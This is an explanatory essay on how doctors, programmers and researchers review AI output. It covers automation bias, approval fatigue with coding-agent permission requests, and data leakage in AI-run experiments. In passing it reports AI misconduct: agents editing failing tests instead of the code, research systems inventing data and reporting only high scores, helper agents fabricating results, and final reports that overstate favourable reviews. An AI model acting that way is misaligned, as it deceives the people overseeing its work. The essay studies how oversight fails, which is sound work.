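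People don't always use such a reference when they have one. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) found that fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when they had incorrect alerts than when they had no alerts. Participants who spent a smaller share of their time viewing references made more errors. They resemble the students in the flight task, who had accurate gauges but often failed to look at them. Difficulty of verification may explain why careful doctors still make mistakes with mammograms, but people also follow bad advice that they could have checked conclusively.

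If difficulty does matter, showing the reasoning behind a diagnosis might help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 American radiologists who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no advice. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 alone, with step-by-step reasoning, or at the top of a list of five possibilities. GPT-4 was by then an old model, and the researchers left its natural errors in place. Its first diagnosis was wrong in 25% of cases when given alone, 20% with step-by-step reasoning and 35% with the list.

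Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without advice. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 30% of the time, as did radiologists who saw only a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses gave the model's first answer 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong, although a list ought to encourage doctors to consider alternatives. These percentages don't measure the effect of the advice alone, because the radiologists must have made some of the same mistakes independently and the advice was wrong on different cases in each format.

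The step-by-step format also came with better diagnoses. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the format's advantage was no longer significant. That comparison excluded many cases where advice could have made a difference, so it doesn't show that the reasoning was useless. But *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased answers from a model greatly reduced its benefit to doctors, and that additional step-by-step reasoning did not restore that benefit. The side view that helped air traffic controllers catch bad advice showed them the traffic itself, whereas a language model's explanation can repeat the misreading that produced its diagnosis.

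## Programmers reviewing AI-generated code

A programmer reviewing AI-written code has one advantage over a doctor reading a mammogram with a computer's help, because the programmer can run the code and see what it does. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request. A colleague reads it, comments and either approves it or asks for corrections, and someone then merges the approved change into the main version. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves, now open pull requests too. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

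### Which evidence is independent

A reviewer typically receives the changed lines of code, a summary by the agent that wrote them, and the results of automated tests. These tests are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with an expected answer.

The summary is the weakest evidence of the three because, like a language model's explanation of its diagnosis, it can repeat the misunderstanding behind the work. The reviewer can still use it to decide where to look. Explanatory text also affects what programmers accept. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), programmers tried to solve a problem and then received an AI-generated solution with or without comments. The comments significantly affected how much of the solution they adopted, whatever their expertise, although comments don't change what code does. The comments may have helped them understand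 the solution, so this effect isn't necessarily a bias.

Tests seem more like the always-correct gauges in Skitka's flight task, but a test is correct only if its expected answer is correct, and someone has to work out that answer.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in short programs, including one that calculates an insurance premium for part of a year. The buggy program divides the annual premium by 365, when the convention is to divide by the actual number of days in the year. If the annual premium is €732 in a leap year, 100 days should cost €200, but the program charges €200.55. An AI system that wrote this program and then a test for it would probably put €200.55 in the test as the correct answer, so the test would pass.

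Tests written by the same system that wrote the code catch slips such as a mistyped variable, because an agent can make a slip in the code without repeating it in the test. They are much worse at catching misunderstandings, which the code and the test are likely to share. An agent that sees a test fail may also change the test instead of the code.

Write *p* for the share of changes that are faulty and *m* for the share of faulty changes that pass the tests, and assume that sound changes always pass. The chance that a change is faulty even though it passed is then

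*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If 10% of changes are faulty and the tests miss 20% of those, about 2% of the changes that pass are faulty. If the tests instead miss 70% of the faulty changes, because the agent repeated its misunderstandings in the tests, that share rises to about 7%, but the reviewer sees the same passing results in both cases.

Tests that existed before the change and that the agent did not edit are better evidence, and so are cases the reviewer works out by hand. Both can be wrong, but they are less likely to repeat the agent's mistake.

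A second AI system isn't necessarily an independent check on the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* asked AI reviewers to find one planted bug in each of five functions. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and on whether the bug broke a convention that couldn't be inferred from the code. The exact rates mean little because each bug counts for 20 percentage points, but an AI reviewer without information on how insurers count days has no basis to flag the number 365 as an error.

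Programmers seem to understand much of this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. For AI-written changes, 55% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was enough evidence for approval, compared with 29% for human-written ones. Respondents also relied less on test coverage when the change was AI-written. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one.

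### Experiments with AI labels

Reviewers' behaviour may differ from what they report in surveys, and one recent experiment found a partial mismatch. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners who each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a segment with the label and others saw it without.

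Participants looked longer at segments with the label. On one complex 25-line segment, they spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer. But their eyes moved in steps of the same length whether or not the code was labeled. Khojah and colleagues treat short steps as a sign of close reading, and conclude that participants took more time but were no more thorough, although many said they had been more thorough.

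The conclusion depends heavily on that measure. In the Berlin experiments, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer than the others on each reading that contradicted it. Khojah and colleagues cite research linking time spent looking at buggy code to the number of bugs found, so the extra seconds may have helped reviewers find faults. The researchers could have checked this, because they had planted faults in all four files, but they chose not to score whether anyone detected them.

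Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment that measured this kind of error. Singh and colleagues (not the group that studied engine gauges) asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code revision. The revision was either correct or incorrect, and it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI system. The label had no statistically supported effect on the developers' decisions. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex, as one would expect if advice misleads people more when it is hard to verify.

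Other experiments with labels found either no difference or more suspicion of machines:

- Huang and colleagues had 37 students review changes with human or machine labels. The students accepted the machine-labelled ones slightly less often, although the machine in question was an older automated repair tool.
- Tang and colleagues had 28 students repair AI-generated code. Students who knew where it came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better.
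- *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) varied what reviewers knew about the author of identical code. Disclosing the use of AI did not bias their ratings of the code or of the author's competence, but the author's seniority biased both.

The last of these also cites a study by Gai and colleagues at a large technology company, where reviewers did penalise the use of AI, but the penalty came only from those who had not adopted it themselves. If non-adopters are the source of the suspicion, it may fade as more programmers use the tools.

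None of these experiments found that an AI label made reviewers as a group more lenient. This is evidence against the idea that programmers defer to AI as an authority, but much weaker evidence against automation bias in general. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong directives. They had also seen it give dozens of correct directives, whereas Khojah's participants encountered an unfamiliar tool in a one-hour session. Researchers can use a label to test what people already believe about AI, but not whether a long run of sound changes makes them careless.

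### Security flaws in code written with an assistant

Earlier research compared programmers with and without an AI assistant. In 2022, Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. *HiLDe* (2025) cites several later studies confirming that programmers wrote less secure code with an assistant.

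The assistants of 2022 are long out of date, and the security gap may have shrunk since. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) examined 2,315 pieces of code that language models had produced in real conversations with developers, and found 56 vulnerabilities. They conclude that such code is about as likely to be vulnerable as code that developers write themselves. This is compatible with the result of Perry and colleagues, who studied what people produced with a model's help rather than the model's output alone.

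We can't infer from better models whether people still have the unjustified confidence that Perry and colleagues found. If an assistant makes fewer mistakes, programmers have more reason to be confident, but they also get less practice at finding the mistakes that remain.

Perry's participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, but the two jobs are becoming harder to separate. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and observed them at work with AI assistants. It found that they now thought about security mainly when reviewing code, whereas they used to think about it while writing. The sample is too small to show how common this change is. Where it has happened, reviewers have to catch flaws that the code's author would once have avoided.

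### What an approval rate can show

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code also ask for permission to act, for example to delete a file or run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93% in *the human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve requests without reading them, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

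They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it. Suppose that 95% of requests are sound. A perfect reviewer would approve exactly that 95%. A reviewer who read none of the requests and rejected one in 20 at random would also approve 95%, including 95% of the bad ones.

To draw a conclusion from the rate, we need to know how many requests are bad. Write *A* for the approval rate and *f* for the share of requests that deserve rejection. Even if users rejected nothing except bad requests, the share of bad requests they approved would be at least

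1 − (1 − *A*) / *f*.

With *A* at 97%, if 10% of requests were bad, users must have approved at least 70% of the bad ones. If only 1% were bad, the formula gives a negative number, so users could have caught every one. Most requests are probably for routine commands, so a 97% approval rate could reflect excellent reviewing.

The same problem affects Anthropic's comparison of plans with permission requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic offers this difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely, but a far larger share of plans may deserve rejection, since a plan can be unsuitable just because the user wanted something else.

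Anthropic also ran an experiment that directly measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier that Anthropic had built to replace permission requests blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

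| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have stopped only six more dangerous commands (943 instead of 937), so a second check by these people would have added almost no protection.

A detection rate of 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command is very poor, and unlike the approval rate, it can't simply reflect how rare such commands are. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. By the rule for when checking is worthwhile, that gave them little reason to read each request. Programmers working on their own projects may be more careful. Anthropic was also using the results to justify making the classifier the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

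Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the learned carelessness that the Berlin experiments looked for but didn't clearly find. The decline could also come from tiredness or from differences between testers, since those who clicked through requests fastest would be more likely to reach 50.

Even a reliable figure for missed dangers would not by itself establish automation bias. If reviewers approve 40% of faulty changes by an AI system and 40% of equally faulty changes by colleagues, their reviewing is poor, but not because an AI system wrote the code. Anthropic's study did not make this comparison. Singh's experiment did and found no clear difference, but it varied only the label. A fuller test would plant the same faults in two sets of changes and give only one group of reviewers the agent's summary and tests.

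Developers who review code carefully aren't necessarily careful about approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve several risky types of action, such as running destructive commands, without close review. Diffs may help by giving developers something concrete to check, or cautious developers may be more likely to inspect diffs.

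### Reviewing twice as much code

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

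| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge and revert rates as stable and interpret them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

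The merge rate is poor evidence of quality, as the researchers acknowledge, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If code got worse and reviewers got more lenient, the rate could stay the same. The rate also fell somewhat, as the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more pull requests, or developers may have abandoned more once they took less effort to produce.

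Reverts are more informative, because they happen after the merge. But a revert requires someone to notice a fault and decide to undo the change. The share of merged changes that developers revert is

share that are faulty × share of faulty changes that someone notices and reverts.

If 4% of changes are faulty and developers revert half of those, the revert rate is 2%. If 8% are faulty and developers revert a quarter of those, the rate is still 2%. People who read less of the code may well notice fewer of its faults, so the share of changes that are faulty could plausibly rise while the share of faulty changes that developers revert falls. Rapid growth also lowers the company's figure, because it compares reverts of older changes with a larger number of new ones.

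The stable revert rate makes it unlikely that AI-written changes often broke the product at once, because developers would have had to revert many more of them. It doesn't rule out an increase in subtle faults, or in code that works but that nobody understands. Bug fixes per developer rose to about 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes concerned old defects or new ones. They did find that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same repository than to add a feature.

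Approving a change without comment doesn't prove complacency, because the reviewer may have read it carefully and found nothing to say. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of AI-written pull requests on GitHub, counts uncommented changes as unreviewed only because it can't distinguish a silent review from no review. But at He's company, reviewers with twice the load commented on no more changes than before. If their scrutiny and the quality of the code had stayed the same, the number of changes they commented on should have roughly doubled too. Either the code improved a great deal, or the automated reviewers caught what people would have mentioned, or people looked less closely.

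He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. So reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. The decline seems more likely to come from having too much to review, much as the manual tasks in the 1993 experiments drew people's attention away from the gauges.

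The two shares add up to 152%, so by the end at least 52% of pull requests must have had both a human and an automated review. An earlier experiment suggests how the automated review may affect the human one. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code either by themselves or starting from a review that ChatGPT had written or appeared to have written. Those who started from a review adopted 89% of the issues it raised, which may be reasonable if most were real. But they concentrated on the places it had flagged. Those who started from ChatGPT's own review found more trivial issues than developers working alone, and the issues they found were less severe. As with the prompts on mammograms, the greater danger may be that reviewers miss problems the machine didn't flag.

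### Evidence from other projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and development. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap, which suggests that it came from a few very prolific accounts. For accounts that automatically submit large numbers of changes, the review rate was below 30%.

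*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. AI-assisted contributions from people with little previous responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work. The study didn't establish why, but these contributors may have used AI for small, safe tasks that needed little review.

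Commercial reviewers can be much stricter. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, describes a year-long study of 3.52 million changes at a large technology company. AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many review threads that blocked approval as other changes, and 1.39 times as many comments. The reviewers were clearly not approving everything, but they may have objected more because the AI-generated code had more problems, not because they examined it more closely.

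*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them. Merged pull requests written by agents were less likely to have introduced a bug than those written by humans, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the periods compared. This is mild evidence against the fear that reviewers are approving unusually faulty AI-written code. However, the method counts only bugs discovered since, and developers may have given the agents easier work.

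## Researchers approving AI-run experiments

A programmer can run AI-written code to see what it does. A researcher can likewise rerun an AI agent's experiment, but will usually get the same number again, even if that number doesn't support the agent's conclusion. To approve the experiment, the researcher has to judge whether it measured the right thing.

AI companies now give AI models a good deal of research that needs such approval. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic derived it from internal work records, including Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

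### A three-point gain from leaked data

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare two ways of training a model to answer science questions. Method A uses a standard set of training examples, and method B adds more examples from a public collection. The agent tests both on the same 1,000 questions, reports that A got 70% right and B got 73%, and recommends switching to B. But the public collection included 100 of the test questions with their answers. Researchers call this data leakage, meaning that training used information that should have been available only for the test.

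Assume that B is really no better than A, so it would also get 70% of new questions right, but that it gets every leaked question right because it has memorised the answer. If a share *g* of the test questions leaked, B's score is

0.70 × (1 − *g*) + 1.00 × *g* = 0.70 + 0.30*g*.

With 10% of the questions leaked, B scores 73%, so the leak accounts for the whole gain. Repeating the training with a different random starting point would produce about the same gain, and a significance test would at most rule out chance. The researcher would have to score the leaked and clean questions separately to expose the leak. Both methods would get 70% of the 900 clean questions right, but on the 100 leaked ones A would get 70% and B 100%. That comparison is easy only if the researcher suspects a leak and can tell which questions leaked.

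### What a reviewer can check

The researcher could approve this work when the agent proposes a plan, reports a result, or writes up a conclusion.

A researcher reviewing a plan has no results to check, only the text and their own knowledge of methods and data. If the plan names the public collection, the researcher can look up whether it contains the test questions. If the plan includes removing any test questions but the agent fails to do so, even a perfect review of the plan won't prevent the leak.

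Plans are also hard to judge, at least for AI models. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one added flaw, typically by changing about 2% of a 1,050-word text. Models then had to pick the sounder design in each of 1,858 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Claude Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. But someone approving a real plan has no sound version to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored each design separately, it gave the original the higher score only about 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy, so these rates apply to fairly difficult cases.

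The models often named the flaw and chose the flawed design anyway. One noted "a minor supervision leak" but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. Telling models that one design was flawed, and what kind of flaw it had, made them considerably more accurate. Human reviewers might likewise do better if asked whether any test question appears in the training data than if just asked to approve the plan.

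After the agent runs the experiment, the researcher can also examine its code, logs and data files. This is the best opportunity to catch the leak, because the files contain the overlap regardless of what the agent writes about them.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such problems in two open-source systems that automate research from the first hypothesis to the finished paper. To find out whether the systems trained on test data, they randomly changed 20% or 30% of the test answers to wrong ones. If 20% of the answers are wrong, a model that has learned the true rule will score only about 80%, so a much higher score would reveal that the system had used the test answers. Neither system had used them, but both sometimes invented their own data or used only part of the data they received, without mentioning it in the papers they wrote.

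Both systems also used test scores to decide which experiments to report. This can create a false gain even if no test questions enter the training data. Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of a method on the same 1,000 questions, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the highest-scoring variant will on average score about 2.7 points above its true accuracy. That is almost the whole gain in the example, and searching the files for overlap would not reveal it. The researcher would have to check the logs to see how many variants the agent had tried.

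Luo and colleagues had a language model audit the research for these failures. With only the final paper, the model classified 51% of cases correctly, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 74% when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from the same research.

A reviewer who approves a written conclusion often has only the paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) notes that AI reviewers who read only a paper's text could not tell if all its ablation studies (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes) were fabricated. A human reviewer with only the text would have the same problem. AI-written papers do contain wrong numbers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues in which five of 12 experiments failed to run properly and four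 of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers.

Missing information is harder still to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system might have caught many errors partly by raising many objections. A paper about method B could easily conceal the leak through a similar deletion, by leaving out where the extra examples came from.

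### Five ways to approve the leaked result

If the researcher approves the switch to B, the mistake could have happened in any of five ways. In the table, "data split" means the division of the data into a training part and a test part.

| What happened | Kind of error | What might have caught the leak |
|---|---|---|
| An automated check raised no alarm, and nobody looked for a leak | Omission | A check designed to find overlap |
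| The reviewer accepted the recommendation without opening the data split | Commission, by not looking | Opening the data split |
| The reviewer opened the split but did not register the overlap | Commission, by looking but not seeing | Having to write down how many questions overlapped |
| The reviewer saw the overlap and decided that it didn't matter | Commission, by discounting | Scoring the clean questions separately |
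| The reviewer could not have recognised the overlap | Neither complacency nor automation bias | A reviewer with other knowledge, or better evidence |

The absence of an alert from an automated check is informative only about the problems the check looks for. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work a week for further automated review, according to Mint, and about 50 of these reach a person. The system looks for threats and for troubling behaviour that develops gradually, not for flawed comparisons, so the absence of an alert would give the researcher no information about the data split. By contrast, a mammogram without a prompt was evidence that a woman was healthy, because the program had searched it for cancer.

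Discounting the overlap is a mistake only if the overlap is large enough to change the conclusion. In this example, a 10% overlap produces all of the gain, even though it sounds minor. If only 1% of the questions had leaked, B would have gained 0.3 points from them, and a reviewer who dismissed the overlap would have been right that B was better.

In the last row, the reviewer may have examined everything carefully. Suppose the public collection contained reworded test questions. The reviewer searches both files for identical questions, finds none and approves the result. Or suppose the reviewer is a biologist who sees the overlap but never learned why it is a problem. Neither mistake fits Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, because more attention would not have helped either reviewer.

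Checking which files a reviewer opened can't distinguish this case from looking but not seeing. Experimenters could tell them apart by giving similar reviewers the same files without the agent's recommendation and asking them to assess the comparison. If these reviewers missed the overlap just as often, the recommendation would not be the cause of the mistake, and making reviewers accountable or warning them about automation bias would be unlikely to prevent it.

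### How the work differs from the laboratory tasks

Skitka's students could settle any disagreement with the aid by reading the gauges, which they knew were always right. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, plays a similar role in mathematics. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an AI system generated the arguments, while staff helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. A reader who trusts Lean doesn't need to follow the whole argument, but still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Without formalisation, experts have to check the proof itself. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

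No such program can establish that method B is better than method A. A program can search for copied test questions, but someone still has to decide whether the comparison was fair, and competent people may disagree. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning assess 210 of the flaws they had planted. The reviewers judged 44 to be ambiguous or not real flaws, usually because they considered the altered design a reasonable alternative. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases in this sample, so the share of disputed flaws would be lower across the whole set.

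Checking research can also take as long as doing it. A student in the Berlin experiments could open the readings for a diagnosis in seconds. A researcher might need a few minutes to search for identical questions, but to find out whether B is better, they might have to assemble clean data, then retrain and test both methods. If an agent saves 20 hours of work and a full check takes 20 hours, delegating the work and checking it fully saves no time. The realistic choice is therefore between partial checks, and a researcher who skips the full check isn't necessarily complacent.

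In laboratory studies, people often learned of a mistake within a minute, when a warning light stayed red. A research error may go unnoticed for months, or forever. Suppose that 10% of an agent's results are wrong, each wrong result wastes 40 hours of later work, and a one-hour check catches 60% of errors. Each check then saves an average of 2.4 hours of later work. But if only one in ten wrong results is ever discovered, the researcher sees an error rate of 1%, and a check would seem to save only about 15 minutes. A researcher who learned from this experience and weighed the hours perfectly would stop checking, even though a check saves more time than it takes. Delayed or missing feedback can therefore lead even attentive researchers to check too little.

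Students in the flight task received a brief directive, whereas a research agent can add pages of justification to its recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but reduce this over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. An explanation that points to the two data files might therefore help a reviewer find the overlap, while a fluent account of why B should work better might discourage the reviewer from looking. People may also adopt the AI's reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those the model suggested.

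Research errors can also look like success. A gauge in the red zone looks like a problem, but a data leak raises the score, which is what the researcher hoped for. Suppose an agent tries 100 ideas, of which ten really help. Of the other 90, nine have a leak that raises the score and nine have a bug that lowers it. The agent repairs or drops the ideas that score badly and reports the 19 that score well. Only 9% of its experiments had a leak, but nine of the 19 gains it reports (47%) are false. Luo and colleagues found this kind of selection in both of the systems they tested, which favoured experiments with high test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. Because of this selection, an agent's overall error rate can greatly understate how often its reported gains are false.

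### How people have judged AI-run research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had researchers judge an AI agent's attempts to answer questions they had already worked on. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers that the researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and additional computing for its experiments. It completed all the engineering and wrote a paper, which at least one of the original authors graded.

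The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, and to conclusions that didn't follow from the results. In one case, the agent tried a few signals, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no signal could work. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

These researchers didn't defer to the agent, but they had unusual advantages. They had spent months on the questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in such depth takes experts days. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Someone who gives an agent an unfamiliar question and has an hour to read the answer is in a much weaker position to judge it.

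The study also provides little evidence about whether reviewers catch hidden errors. The main faults were apparent from the papers, and nobody had planted a leak to test whether the reviewers would find it. Both papers were poor, so the study shows that experts can reject bad AI-run research, but not how often they would approve a flawed paper that looked good.

Some errors occurred out of the reviewers' sight. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in the logs in which helper agents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. The agent also found a statistical error in one of the projects after a second experiment seemed to reverse the project's earlier finding. The surprising result gave the agent a reason to look again, which a three-point gain for a method that everyone expected to work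 would not have done.

The agents' final reports also made the feedback they had received look better than it was. They could consult three outside AI reviewing tools, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this recommendation as important context, although the other two tools and the agents' own reviews were much less favourable. A researcher who read only the final report could mistake that recommendation for independent support.

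When reviewers accept a flawed AI-written paper, automation bias may not be the cause, because ordinary peer review is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have turned down about half of the papers that the first accepted. NeurIPS also doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line.

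Experiments with authorship labels give no sign that evaluators are especially lenient towards AI-written research. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes work by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators read identical passages from German theses and favoured those with a human label, even when the label was false. This agrees with the experiments on AI labels in code review, but neither can show whether a long run of sound results makes people careless.

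Some evidence also suggests that automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not, though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate. All four studies that did not report bias used experts on tasks suited to their field. Three studies did find bias under similar conditions, but their evidence for it was much weaker than in the others. Many of the remaining studies used online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. This is some reason to expect researchers to check results they care about more carefully than students check a simulated engine. However, the studies differed in many other ways, and a researcher with a stake in method B may hope that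 the gain is real.

The evidence on people who approve AI-run experiments is very thin. The planted-error studies by Litvak and by Ebadian and colleagues tested AI reviewers. Ebadian's human validators knew that each pair contained a tampered design, and the researchers say the exercise did not measure unaided human performance. A study of people could count how often someone makes a correct judgement and then abandons it for the system's wrong one, a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) attributes to Goddard and colleagues. The researchers taking part could assess the design and data of the comparison before seeing the agent's recommendation, and again afterwards. This would measure discounting well, but it would miss people who never look at the data split in ordinary work, because the first assessment would make them look.

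It is also unclear how much time researchers now spend on each approval. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research is keeping pace with its acceleration, and they propose measures to track this. One outside assessment suggests that the reviewing workload could be growing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found in November 2026 that people remained in control and mostly used AI as a research assistant. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are often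 poor judges of their own productivity. But if a researcher received 12 times as many results and spent the same total time reviewing them, a result that would have had an hour of review would get five minutes.
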